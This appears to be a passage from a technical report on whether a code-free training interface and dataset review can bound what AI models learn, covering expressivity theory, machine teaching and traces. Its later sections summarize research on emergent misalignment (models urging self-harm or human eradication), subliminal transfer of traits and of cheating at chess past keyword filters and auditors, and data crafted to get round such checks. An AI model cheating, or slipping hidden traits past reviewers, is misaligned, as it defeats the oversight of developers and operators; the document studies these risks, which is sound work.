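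Counting every parameter, the models in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter on the six largest datasets, close to the figure from Allen-Zhu and Li. The paper tuned the training settings much more carefully than earlier work and found that the number of facts a small transformer can memorize grows exponentially with its width. That seems to challenge the range above, but every new person or place also added a row to the model's vocabulary table, which made up 99% of all parameters for the largest dataset. The models had one layer and learned fewer than 50,000 facts, so the agreement is encouraging but is only weak evidence about large models.

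All three experiments measure how much a model can store when researchers try to fill it. Ordinary training may store less. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained model by its training process. A "student" model generates candidate batches of text, and a "teacher" model, which learns from real data, selects one for the student to train on. The description records only these selections, and anyone with the student's starting point can use it to rebuild the student exactly. It is short because each selection requires bits only to the extent that the two models' predictions disagree.

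For models trained with the most efficient balance of size and data, this description takes about 1 bit per parameter, and less as models grow. It describes the student, which approximates the teacher, and a shorter description may exist.

The log of an ordinary training run gives a cruder estimate:

∑ [log₂ 1/*P*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ) − log₂ 1/*P*(*z*ᵢ)],

where *z*ᵢ is the *i*-th piece of training data, *P*ᵢ is the model just before it trains on that piece, and *P* is the final model. On a graph of the loss during training, this is the area between the curve and its final level. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that a quantity of this kind bounds the description length of the trained parameters from above, if one measures that length against the range of models that the same training procedure could have produced. Finzi and colleagues treat the estimate as a heuristic and find that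 it usually comes out several times higher than the stricter method. An operator could still use it to compare runs cheaply.

At 1 to 3.6 bits per parameter, the model from specification B would hold 64 to 230 billion bits. Even the lower figure is 4 million times the size of the specification and 800 times the allowance for code, so more than 99% of the content would have to come from the data. The estimate extrapolates from much smaller models, but it would have to be too high by a factor of several hundred before the code could account for most of the content.

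### Why the accounting sets no ceiling on skill

The number of bits in a model is a poor measure of what it can do. The models that Morris and colleagues trained on random tokens stored as much information as they could hold, but had no useful skill. By contrast, the game-playing system AlphaZero reached superhuman strength from a short program and the rules of the game, without any human games. *K* ignores computing time, so a short program that takes thousands of hours to run still counts as a short description of its output.

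Finzi and colleagues demonstrate this with cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells that are either on or off, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify one. The researchers applied a rule 48 times to a random row of 64 cells and trained a transformer to predict the result. With rule 15, the model quickly learned everything there was to learn. With rule 30, it made no progress because the output was effectively random to it. With rule 54, it kept improving throughout training and learned a large amount of structure. The model learned very different amounts from the three sets of data, even though the programs that generated them were the same length and almost identical.

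In a related experiment with rule 54, one model had to predict the final row at once, while another could write out intermediate rows first. With little compute, the first model did better, and it stored more and more information about recurring patterns. Beyond a certain amount of compute, the second model suddenly overtook it, probably because it had learned to apply the rule step by step. The second model held less information than the first because the exact method is short.

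An operator therefore cannot cap a model's skill by limiting the length of the specification, or even the total size of the inputs. A model could learn a great deal from an approved synthetic data generator only a few lines long if the run had enough compute.

### What a transformer cannot compute in one pass

Architecture does impose some limits that no choice of data can remove. The best understood concerns transformers that answer immediately, without writing any intermediate tokens. Such a model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Theorists compare it to a circuit, a network of simple gates that each compute a basic operation on bits. The relevant class, called TC⁰, contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. (A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are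 1.)

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains why one-pass transformers stay inside TC⁰. A small circuit can compute each part of a layer, using majority gates for the averages in attention. Because the number of layers is fixed, stacking these circuits gives a circuit of fixed depth. The result assumes that numerical precision grows only slowly with input length, which is a reasonable idealization of real hardware.

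Some simple tasks probably lie outside this class. One likely example is finding the final order of five cups in a row after a long list of instructions, each of which rearranges them. A person can follow the instructions one at a time, but a circuit of fixed depth has to combine a list of any length in a fixed number of stages. Most theorists believe this is impossible, but nobody has proved it. It is also unknown whether TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

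Letting the model write intermediate tokens removes most of the restriction. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the model's expressive power grows with the number of intermediate tokens. The table below combines their results for an input of *n* tokens with later ones that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey.

| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can compute |
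|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About *n* | Any task that needs a fixed amount of memory, such as tracking the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can compute |

The proof shows how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each new token records the symbol written, the direction of movement and the machine's new state for one step. To take the next step, the transformer adds up the past movements to find the machine's position on the tape, then retrieves the symbol last written there. The text it has already produced serves as its memory. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly shows that *T* intermediate tokens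 are enough to compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can.

Early proofs that attention can simulate any Turing machine relied on idealized forms of attention that no commercial model uses. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that softmax attention, the standard form, can do this too, which makes the theory much more relevant to real systems.

Work since 2025 has found ways around the limit that do not require the model to write out intermediate steps. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer can tell whether two points in a graph are connected, a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. Extra width hardly helps unless it becomes impractically large. According to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), a model that reuses its layers and has blank tokens can solve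 even more problems, up to all those that parallel computers can solve very quickly. A training interface that caps the number of layers therefore restricts the model more than one that caps width, and a field for repeating layers would loosen that restriction.

These limits provide little assurance about safety. They describe what happens as inputs grow without end, and a model with 80 layers can handle many sequential problems of ordinary length. TC⁰ is also a rich class that includes multiplying and sorting numbers. The chess model from Ruoss and colleagues plays at grandmaster level against humans without searching or writing out its reasoning.

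Anyone with the weights can also let the model write as many intermediate tokens as their compute budget allows. The theorems show only that suitable weights exist, so training still has to find them. But developers already train reasoning models to write long chains of intermediate steps.

### An architecture that does bound capability

The claim that architecture leaves capability open has a clear counterexample. Consider an interface that offers only linear regression on a table with twenty columns of numbers. Every model it can produce has the form

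*y* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₂₀*x*₂₀,

and consists of 21 numbers. More data or computing power can improve those numbers, but the result is always a weighted sum. An operator can establish this before anyone submits a request, which is exactly what it means to bound capability.

The ceiling is very low. Suppose two of the columns contain only 0 or 1, and the model should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. If *f*(*a*, *b*) is the model's output with the other columns held fixed, then every weighted sum satisfies

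*f*(0, 0) + *f*(1, 1) = *f*(0, 1) + *f*(1, 0).

The task requires the left side to be 0 and the right side to be 2, so no weights can solve it. A user could get around this by adding 190 columns, one for the product of each pair of inputs. With a column for the product of every combination of inputs, about a million in all, the model could compute any function of twenty yes-or-no inputs, but it still could never take more than those twenty.

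The guarantee holds only if the twenty columns contain plain measurements and the regression runs once. A column containing a language model's judgement would give the regression access to that model's abilities. Linear predictors can also learn far more when they read back their own outputs, as Danhofer and colleagues note. Even a weak model can do harm, for example if a bank uses a twenty-column regression to refuse loans unfairly.

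An architecture restricted enough to give this guarantee rules out nearly everything that people now want from AI. A weighted sum of twenty numbers cannot translate a letter, write a program or recognize a face. A slightly richer family does not help much. Danhofer and colleagues compare networks with one hidden layer to deep networks whose structure matches the task. To approximate a function of *d* inputs to within error ε, the shallow network may need on the order of ε⁻ᵈ parameters, while the deep one needs about *d*ε⁻². With twenty inputs and an error of 0.1, that is 10²⁰ parameters against 2,000, ignoring constant factors. Banning depth would therefore make many harmless functions impractical along with the harmful ones.

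A bank or an insurer could do much of its routine forecasting through an interface limited to linear regression. But a laboratory that wants AI systems to develop language models needs an interface that offers a model family containing useful language models, and that same family contains dangerous ones.

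## Training data as a program

If the data largely determines which function a transformer learns, then choosing data is a little like programming. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy makes this comparison in *Software 2.0* (2017). In ordinary programming, a compiler turns source code into a file that a computer can run. Karpathy argues that a neural network's source code is its dataset and architecture, which training compiles into the final network. The architecture supplies only a rough skeleton. When a network fails on a rare case, its developers usually add more examples of that case rather than change the code.

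Karpathy expected software teams to split, with a few programmers maintaining the training code and everyone else editing datasets. A declarative training interface enforces this split because its maintainers write the code and its users choose the data. If a dataset is a kind of source code, those users are still programming, and a ban on code restricts them less than it seems to. Karpathy's comparison is informal, but theorists have since made large parts of it precise.

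### Choosing data to produce a chosen model

Machine learning starts with a dataset and looks for a model that fits it. Machine teaching starts with the model and looks for a dataset that will produce it. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, write the designer's problem as

minimize over *D*: risk(*A*(*D*)) + η · cost(*D*),

where *D* is the dataset, *A* is the learning algorithm and *A*(*D*) is the model that it produces. The risk measures how far that model is from the target, the cost might be the number of examples, and η sets how much the cost matters. The designer cannot change *A* and controls the result only through *D*. An attacker who sends a spam filter carefully written emails in order to shift its cutoff is solving a problem of this kind.

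Suppose the target function takes a number between 0 and 1 and returns "yes" if it is at least 0.62 and "no" otherwise. The learning algorithm is given the form of this rule but not the cutoff, and it picks any cutoff that fits the examples. If the examples are *n* random numbers, labeled correctly, the gap between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" is roughly 1/*n*, so an error of 0.001 takes about 1,000 examples. An algorithm that can choose which numbers are labeled halves the gap each time and needs about 10. A designer who already knows the cutoff needs two: 0.6195 labeled "no" and 0.6205 labeled "yes". Two examples would also be enough for an error of one in a billion if the designer placed them closer together.

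The smallest number of examples that works is the teaching dimension. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, define it for a target model *h*\* and a learning algorithm *A* as

TD(*h*\*, *A*) = the size of the smallest *D* for which *A*(*D*) = {*h*\*}.

The condition means that the algorithm is left with only the target model. In their example, the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, the cutoff can be any whole number from 1 to 11, and the algorithm keeps every cutoff that fits the data. To teach a cutoff of 9, the designer supplies 8 with "no" and 9 with "yes", so the teaching dimension is 2. A cutoff of 11 gives "no" for every input, and one example, 10 with "no", is enough to teach it.

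Some much larger models can be taught with just as few examples. A support vector machine separates two classes with the flat boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Two examples are enough to teach it any such boundary, in any number of dimensions, if the designer places them directly opposite each other across the boundary and at equal distances from it. With random examples, the number needed grows with the number of dimensions.

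Language models are too complicated for exact solutions like these, but Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, found approximate ones by search. They used reinforcement learning to train a generator of synthetic text, rewarding each example according to its calculated effect on a second model. That model received only ordinary fine-tuning on the generated text. In one test, the fine-tuning made the weights of the model's output layer form a QR code. The pattern has no practical use, but it is far from anything a reader would look for in training text. Because the method has to calculate how each example changes the trained model, a designer would probably need a private copy of the base model to prepare the data.

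### Traces that teach any efficient computation

Cutoffs and flat boundaries are very simple functions, but the main theorem of *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) covers every function that a computer can calculate in a reasonable time. For any such function *f*, there is a dataset from which even a linear next-token predictor learns to approximate *f*.

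A linear next-token predictor scores each possible next token with a weighted sum over the tokens so far, then outputs the token with the highest score. It has no attention or hidden layers. It can compute more than a single linear regression because it runs many times, with its earlier outputs as part of the input to each later run.

The dataset has to consist of traces that show the intermediate steps of each computation as well as the answer. The proof relies on linear threshold gates, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a cutoff and 0 otherwise. Any efficient program can be rewritten as a circuit of these gates whose size grows only as a fixed power of the program's running time. A trace lists the output of every gate in order, one token per gate. Each token is then a linear threshold of earlier tokens, and researchers have had efficient methods for learning linear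 thresholds since the perceptron of 1958.

Traces get around the cryptographic barrier to learning such functions from inputs and answers alone. Each token in a trace is both an answer to predict and an input to later predictions, so one hard learning problem becomes a long series of easy ones.

### A worked example: the parity of 1011

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The string 1011 contains three ones, so its parity is 1.

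The parity of two bits is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Linear regression failed on this task, and no single linear threshold can compute it either. Suppose the output is 1 exactly when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ ≥ *c*. To get 00 right, *c* must be greater than 0, and to get 10 and 01 right, *w*₁ and *w*₂ must both be at least *c*. Their sum is then more than *c*, so the input 11 wrongly gives 1. A single threshold also fails on longer strings, since holding all but two bits at 0 gives the same problem.

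An obvious trace would list the running parity *p*ᵢ after each bit *x*ᵢ. This is not quite enough, because *p*ᵢ is itself the parity of two bits, *p*ᵢ₋₁ and *x*ᵢ. One extra token per step solves the problem. Let *a*ᵢ be the AND of those two bits, which is 1 only if both are 1. Then, starting from *p*₀ = 0,

*a*ᵢ = 1 if *p*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ ≥ 2, and 0 otherwise;

*p*ᵢ = 1 if *p*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ − 2*a*ᵢ ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise.

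Both rules are linear thresholds. For the input 1011 they give:

| Step | Bit *x*ᵢ | Previous parity *p*ᵢ₋₁ | AND token *a*ᵢ | *p*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ − 2*a*ᵢ | New parity *p*ᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |

The training example is the input 1011 followed by a trace of eight tokens, 01 01 10 01, and the last token is the parity of the input. A linear predictor trained on enough strings in this format learns suitable weights for each position. It can then compute the parity of a new string by writing out the trace itself.

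A designer can change the program by changing the traces. If every trace skips the third bit, the same predictor with the same objective and settings learns the parity of the other three bits, which for 1011 is 0. Each subset of the bits has its own parity function, so there are 16 for four bits and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. The request forms for any two of these functions could be identical except for the name of the dataset.

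### The price of short traces

Someone has to produce these traces, so their length matters. Malach defines the length complexity of a class of functions as the smallest number of generated tokens with which a given kind of predictor can compute every function in the class. The trace above takes two tokens per bit. With a more efficient circuit, linear predictors can compute any parity of *n* bits using a number of tokens that grows only as log *n*.

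A more powerful predictor that can compute the parity of *k* bits at once needs only about *n*/*k* tokens. But the usual gradient-based methods have to find out which bits matter at each step, and the computation this takes grows exponentially with *k*. With no intermediate steps, it grows as 2ⁿ. Longer traces therefore reduce the computation needed for learning, but the training data takes more work to produce.

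Malach also tested the idea on multiplying two four-digit numbers. A simple network with 775 million parameters and no attention trained for 17 hours on one GPU, using traces that spelled out the method children learn at school. It got 96.9% of products exactly right on pairs of numbers held back from training. Goat, a transformer with 7 billion parameters also trained on worked calculations, scored the same. GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, got 5.3% right.

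The architecture still made some difference. A 70-million-parameter transformer trained on the same kind of traces got only 72% of individual digits right. This shows that good traces are not always enough, but it is not a fair test of attention, because the transformer was less than a tenth the size of the other network.

### Program length and running time

The linear predictors in Malach's theorem can use different weights at every position, so longer computations need more training examples. A real language model applies the same weights at every step. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) study how this reuse affects learning in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. They consider a fixed function, the generator, that reads the text so far and outputs one token. The model applies it *T* times, adding each new token to the text, and the last token is the answer.

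The number of examples needed depends on how flexible the class of possible generators is. A common measure of flexibility is the VC dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For cutoffs on a line, *d* is 1. Joshi and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to *T* × *d* if they show only final answers, but that about *d* × log *T* are enough if they show full traces.

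Two papers from 2026 remove even the logarithm. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, prove that with traces the number of examples need not depend on *T*. They also show that without traces, almost any rate of growth between constant and proportional to *T* occurs for some class of generators. But their bound for traces can be far larger than *d*. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, lower it to the best possible level for two-token vocabularies by training several generators on random resamples of the data and letting them vote on each token. Any one generator may go wrong somewhere in a long trace, but at each step most of them are right. For a trace of a million tokens and 99% confidence, the formula gives 28 generators.

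The larger benefit of traces is that they reduce computing time. Joshi and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn the whole computation from answers alone, even if every step is only a linear threshold. With traces, standard software can find the weights quickly.

They then apply the theory to programs, in the form of Turing machines. A machine with *S* internal states follows a table of 3*S* entries, one for each combination of a state and one of three symbols (0, 1 or blank). Each entry gives the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move, which makes 6*S* possibilities. If each token in a trace records one step, the learning algorithm can work out the current state and symbol from the earlier tokens and copy the next step into its table. For an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, it needs no more than

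*m* = (2/ε) × (3*S* ln 6*S* + ln 1/δ)

traces. For a machine with ten states, 1% error and 99% confidence, that is about 25,500.

The formula does not include running time, so a loop that repeats a billion times needs no more traces than one that repeats ten times, although each trace is much longer and training takes longer. In principle, the same number of examples would be enough without the intermediate steps. But an algorithm given only the answers might have to search through 60³⁰ possible tables, or about 2 × 10⁵³, while an algorithm given traces fills in a single table.

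### Experiments in which the data selects the algorithm

These theorems concern idealized learning algorithms. Several recent experiments test real transformers, and in most of them the researchers kept the architecture and objective fixed and changed only the data.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers to identify which points in a network are connected by a path. The training networks had 20 points, and each pair had an 8% chance of a direct link. The models were almost perfect on new networks of the same kind, but they got almost none completely right when the networks were two separate chains of ten points each. Adding layers and searching widely over training settings did not help.

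The models had learned to count each point's links as a shortcut. This gives the right answer most of the time in random networks, because two points that both have many links are usually connected. The correct method follows links outward from each point. Each layer can triple the distance covered, so two layers can handle paths of up to nine links, the length of the longest path in a chain of ten points. But the training data included networks with longer paths. A two-layer model cannot get those right by following links, so training on them reinforced the shortcut.

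Ye and colleagues then removed every training network with a path longer than nine links. The same kind of two-layer transformer now learned a method that also worked on the two chains. A few over-long networks in the data did no harm, but training data could also be too easy. A one-layer model trained only on very short paths could not handle slightly longer ones. The mathematical explanation applies to a simplified transformer, but standard transformers also showed the nine-link limit and benefited from the removal of long paths.

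*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song et al., 2025) used an even simpler task. Each sequence contains a special trigger token twice, and the model has to repeat whatever followed the first trigger. It can do this by searching for the earlier trigger and copying the next token, a mechanism called an induction head. But in every training sequence, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger equalled the number between the answer and the second trigger. The answer was therefore always halfway through the sequence, so a model could also find it by position alone.

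With three filler tokens in each place, the second trigger is always at position 9 and the answer at position 5. A one-layer transformer trained on such sequences learned mainly to attend from position 9 to position 5. When the number of fillers varied from 3 to 8, the induction head became the stronger mechanism. Either method fits every training sequence perfectly, so training accuracy could not have distinguished them. The difference appeared on test sequences where the two runs of filler had different lengths.

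Kawata and colleagues derive a measure that predicts which mechanism wins. If a share *q*ₗ of the training sequences has filler length *l*, the measure is

*R* = (largest value of *q*ₗ/*l*) / (sum of all values of *q*ₗ/*l*).

The value of *R* is 1 when the length is always 3 and about 0.27 when the length is evenly distributed from 3 to 8. The model learns the general method when *R* falls below a threshold, which shrinks as the number of different trigger tokens rises. In experiments with 8,192 training sequences and 1,024 test sequences, accuracy on the altered sequences generally rose as the lengths became more varied. The same pattern appeared in a three-layer transformer with a standard optimizer, though the change was more gradual.

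Variety had a similar effect in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026). The training sequences came from a set of Markov chains, which are random processes whose next state depends only on the current one. With few chains, a two-layer transformer memorized them and learned to identify which one had produced a given sequence. With many, it learned to estimate the rules of any chain from the sequence itself, including chains absent from training. With intermediate numbers, it first learned the general method, then reverted to memorization as training continued. The number of training steps, though only one field on a form, can therefore also determine which algorithm a user gets.

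Training data can also teach general skills without resembling the tasks that later use them. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained language models on data that contained no language. The data showed 12 × 12 grids of cells changing over time, with each cell in one of ten states. For each sequence, a small neural network with random weights supplied a new rule for updating the cells. To predict the next grid, a model had to work out the rule from the earlier grids. The researchers turned each 2 × 2 block of cells into a token and discarded sequences that a standard compression program could shrink to half their size or less.

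The models trained on 164 million of these tokens, then on ordinary text, mathematics or code. They ended with 4–6% lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error) than models that skipped the first stage, and reached those models' final level 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. The grids even worked better than a first stage of 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. The best grids for code followed simpler rules than the best grids for mathematics and web text, so a designer can adjust the data to the skill.

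The effects on reasoning tests were smaller and less consistent. A model with 1.6 billion parameters solved 37.9% of school mathematics problems instead of 36.6%, given 32 attempts at each. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks with four attempts, the score rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, but the gain on a programming test was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues did not try to teach the model a particular function, so their results are evidence that data can instil general habits of computation, but not that a designer can specify them exactly.

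### Where the comparison with source code fails

A compiler accepts any valid program, but Malach's theorem only guarantees that a suitable dataset exists. The proof generates the traces by running a program that already computes the function. This works for multiplication or parity, but nobody has a program for writing a persuasive letter or finding a new flaw in an operating system. Traces of those skills have to come from people or existing models, and people rarely record all their steps. A published proof, for example, leaves out the false starts. Malach argues that if some program could achieve general intelligence, a simple predictor could in theory learn it from the right data, but warns that such long traces may be costly or impossible to obtain.

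The trained model is also only an approximation. A correct compiler preserves a program's meaning on every input, while the theorems guarantee only a low error rate on inputs like those in the training data, and they assume that the traces contain no mistakes. Small errors add up over long computations. A model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, completes a trace of 1,000 tokens without a mistake only 37% of the time. The two-chain networks of Ye and colleagues show how much worse the results can be on unfamiliar inputs.

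Finally, a dataset has no fixed meaning of its own. A programming language has a definition that every correct compiler follows, but two learning algorithms can turn the same data into different models. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a line through the origin, *y* = θ*x*. Suppose the designer wants θ = 2 and supplies one example, *x* = 1 and *y* = 2. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, returns 2. Ridge regression, which pulls its estimate toward zero, returns

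θ = *xy* / (*x*² + λ),

where λ is the strength of the pull. With λ = 1 the result is 1. To get 2 from ridge regression, the designer has to supply the false example *x* = 1, *y* = 4. Data that looks wrong can thus produce the right model, and data that looks right can produce the wrong one.

A declarative training interface weakens this last objection because its learning algorithm is fixed and its users know or can find out most of the settings. If repeating a job with the same seed gives the same model, a user can treat the service as a compiler for one dialect. Zhu and colleagues also describe designers who know nothing about the learning algorithm and who submit a dataset, measure the resulting model, and adjust the data. This is slower, but it requires only what such an interface already offers.

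### Programming through an interface that forbids code

Suppose an interface rejects all code but accepts any dataset. A designer can write a program on another computer, run it on thousands of random inputs, record every step and upload the record as training text. The specification contains only "transformer", "next-token prediction" and the name of the dataset. Given a new input, the trained model approximates the program by writing out the steps. The ban on code does not prevent this because the program never runs on the training machines.

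This is a roundabout way to copy a program that the designer can already run. It becomes more useful when the designer doesn't know the program. Ye and colleagues gave their models networks and correct answers but left out the long paths. The models learned to follow links through a network without being shown how. Kawata and colleagues got the general copying mechanism by varying the length of some filler. A designer who can recognize good results can search for data that produces them, the way a programmer tests and revises code.

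An AI system is well suited to this because it can write traces in bulk, including traces of its own reasoning, and keep trying new versions. The model in the Thinking Machines Lab demonstration could write code, but it could have done most of its work through a form that accepts uploaded data.

An operator could refuse uploads and let users choose only from existing examples, which Zhu and colleagues call pool-based teaching. Users would still have a good deal of control. In the cutoff problem, a user who can pick only two examples from a pool of 1,000 random ones can choose the closest example on each side of the cutoff and get as good a result as training on all 1,000. Choosing among 50 complete datasets gives much coarser control, because the user has to take everything in each dataset.

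## Why inspecting the data does not settle what the model will learn

An operator who refuses uploads can also review every dataset before putting it on the approved list. People or AI systems would read the examples and reject any dataset in which they found something harmful. This is practical with only 50 datasets, and it would keep out obvious problems such as a collection of phishing emails.

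Reviewing the data makes the interface safe only if reviewers can tell from a dataset what a model trained on it will be able to do (its capability) and what it will tend to do unasked (its disposition). Most of the research concerns disposition. In one experiment described below, fine-tuning made a model answer certain users in German. The model could already write German, and training changed only when it did so. A few experiments also found improved skills. A bad disposition does little damage in a weak model but could do a great deal in one as capable as the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

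### Narrow flaws that cause broad misbehaviour

In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, only on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

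Domingues and colleagues count behaviour as emergent misalignment only if both the question and the harmful content lie outside the subject of the training data, and the model has changed its behaviour rather than become less competent. A model trained on bad medical advice that gives more bad medical advice does not count. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets that induce the effect. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained models on a control version with the same prompts but good answers, and those models showed almost no misalignment. The flawed answers therefore caused the misalignment, rather than the subject or the fine-tuning itself.

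A reviewer would probably reject a dataset of insecure code. But some datasets that cause emergent misalignment contain no harmful examples. One consists of unpopular aesthetic preferences. In a sample from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the user asks the assistant what kind of music it likes, and it says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos.

Suppose a dataset contains 6,000 pieces of bad medical advice. A model can fit it by learning to give bad advice on medical questions, or by learning to give bad advice in general. Every example is consistent with both, so a reviewer cannot tell from the examples which one the model will learn. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, compared the two solutions and found that the general one reaches a lower loss and is more robust to small disturbances.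 Models can learn the narrow solution if the loss also penalises how far their predictions move from a reference, as measured by KL divergence. One intuition for the difference is that the narrow solution requires the model to learn a condition as well as a behaviour. Experts in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict emergent misalignment.

An interface could offer such a penalty as an approved objective. Adjusting the ordinary settings looks less promising. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 learning schedules on one model and one dataset, and none improved behaviour elsewhere while keeping training loss equally low.

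The general solution may also be easy because the model has already learned most of it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of models before and after fine-tuning. They found several features that correspond to a misaligned character, including a "toxic persona" feature that most strongly controlled emergent misalignment. If broad pre-training text has already given a model a representation of such a character, fine-tuning only has to strengthen it. They also report that a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour, but a developer has to notice the problem first. Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that some remedies only hide the problem until a prompt resembles the original training data.

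Other researchers doubt that the effect is so uniform. Li and colleagues rewrote advice datasets as code and a code dataset as advice, without changing the content, and the rate of misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also found that training on advice and training on insecure code changed models internally in quite different directions, which counts against a single representation of misalignment. In the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples seemed to undo the damage almost immediately, mostly because of a difference in response length. This fragility makes datasets harder to review, because two with the same content can have very different effects.

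Even a perfect detector of harmful content would not measure how much each example affects what the model learns. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its test answers were misaligned. They then estimated how much each example had contributed, removed a fifth of the examples and trained again. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

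WildGuard, a classifier that flags harmful text, correctly marked all of the advice as unsafe. But removing the 20% it scored as most harmful did not significantly change the result. The most influential examples also differed between model families, so a dataset that has little effect on one approved base model could have a larger effect on another.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A careful reader can at least spot bad advice and odd tastes in training data. In subliminal learning, however, a model picks up a trait from data with no apparent connection to that trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered this by telling one model, the teacher, to love owls and having it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of the same base model, the student, on the lists. The student inherited the preference for owls although it was fine-tuned only on numbers, as *Beyond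 Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes.

This probably happens because the two copies start with the same weights. The instruction to love owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. One easy way for the student to learn to pick numbers like the teacher is to adjust its weights in a way that also makes it prefer owls. A model with different starting weights would connect owls and numbers differently, and in the original experiments the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

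Dubiński and colleagues tested whether skills can also be passed on this way. They trained a teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. The teacher then answered 11,000 unrelated instructions, and the researchers removed anything involving letter counting or spelling. A student trained on what remained reached 59.8% accuracy on the counting task.

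A harder test used a skill that the student lacked completely. The researchers generated a small neural network with random weights and trained a teacher to predict its outputs, which took 50,000 examples. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the outputs. A student trained on the teacher's word lists and answers to general instructions explained 38%, more than the 27% explained by a simple linear formula. This worked only when the student's training data included the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens. A student trained on the text alone explained none of the variation. An interface that accepts only text would therefore have blocked this skill, though not the letter counting.

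Unsafe behaviour can also transfer this way. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher into cheating at a chess game, for example by overwriting the board, and had it generate number sequences. A student trained on the sequences and the teacher's token probabilities tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested for transfer in agents, using records of a teacher's actions. Neither a keyword filter nor a validated auditor prevented the transfer, which raised the rate of unsafe behaviour by 34.3 percentage points in one setting. Results varied a lot between training runs, and an attempt to transfer a behaviour tied to a trigger failed.

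Training text that contradicts a trait does not seem to stop a student model from learning it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teacher models with a favourite animal paraphrased ordinary text, and student models trained on the paraphrases showed a stronger preference for that animal. The preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins and by 18.1 when it contradicted the preference.

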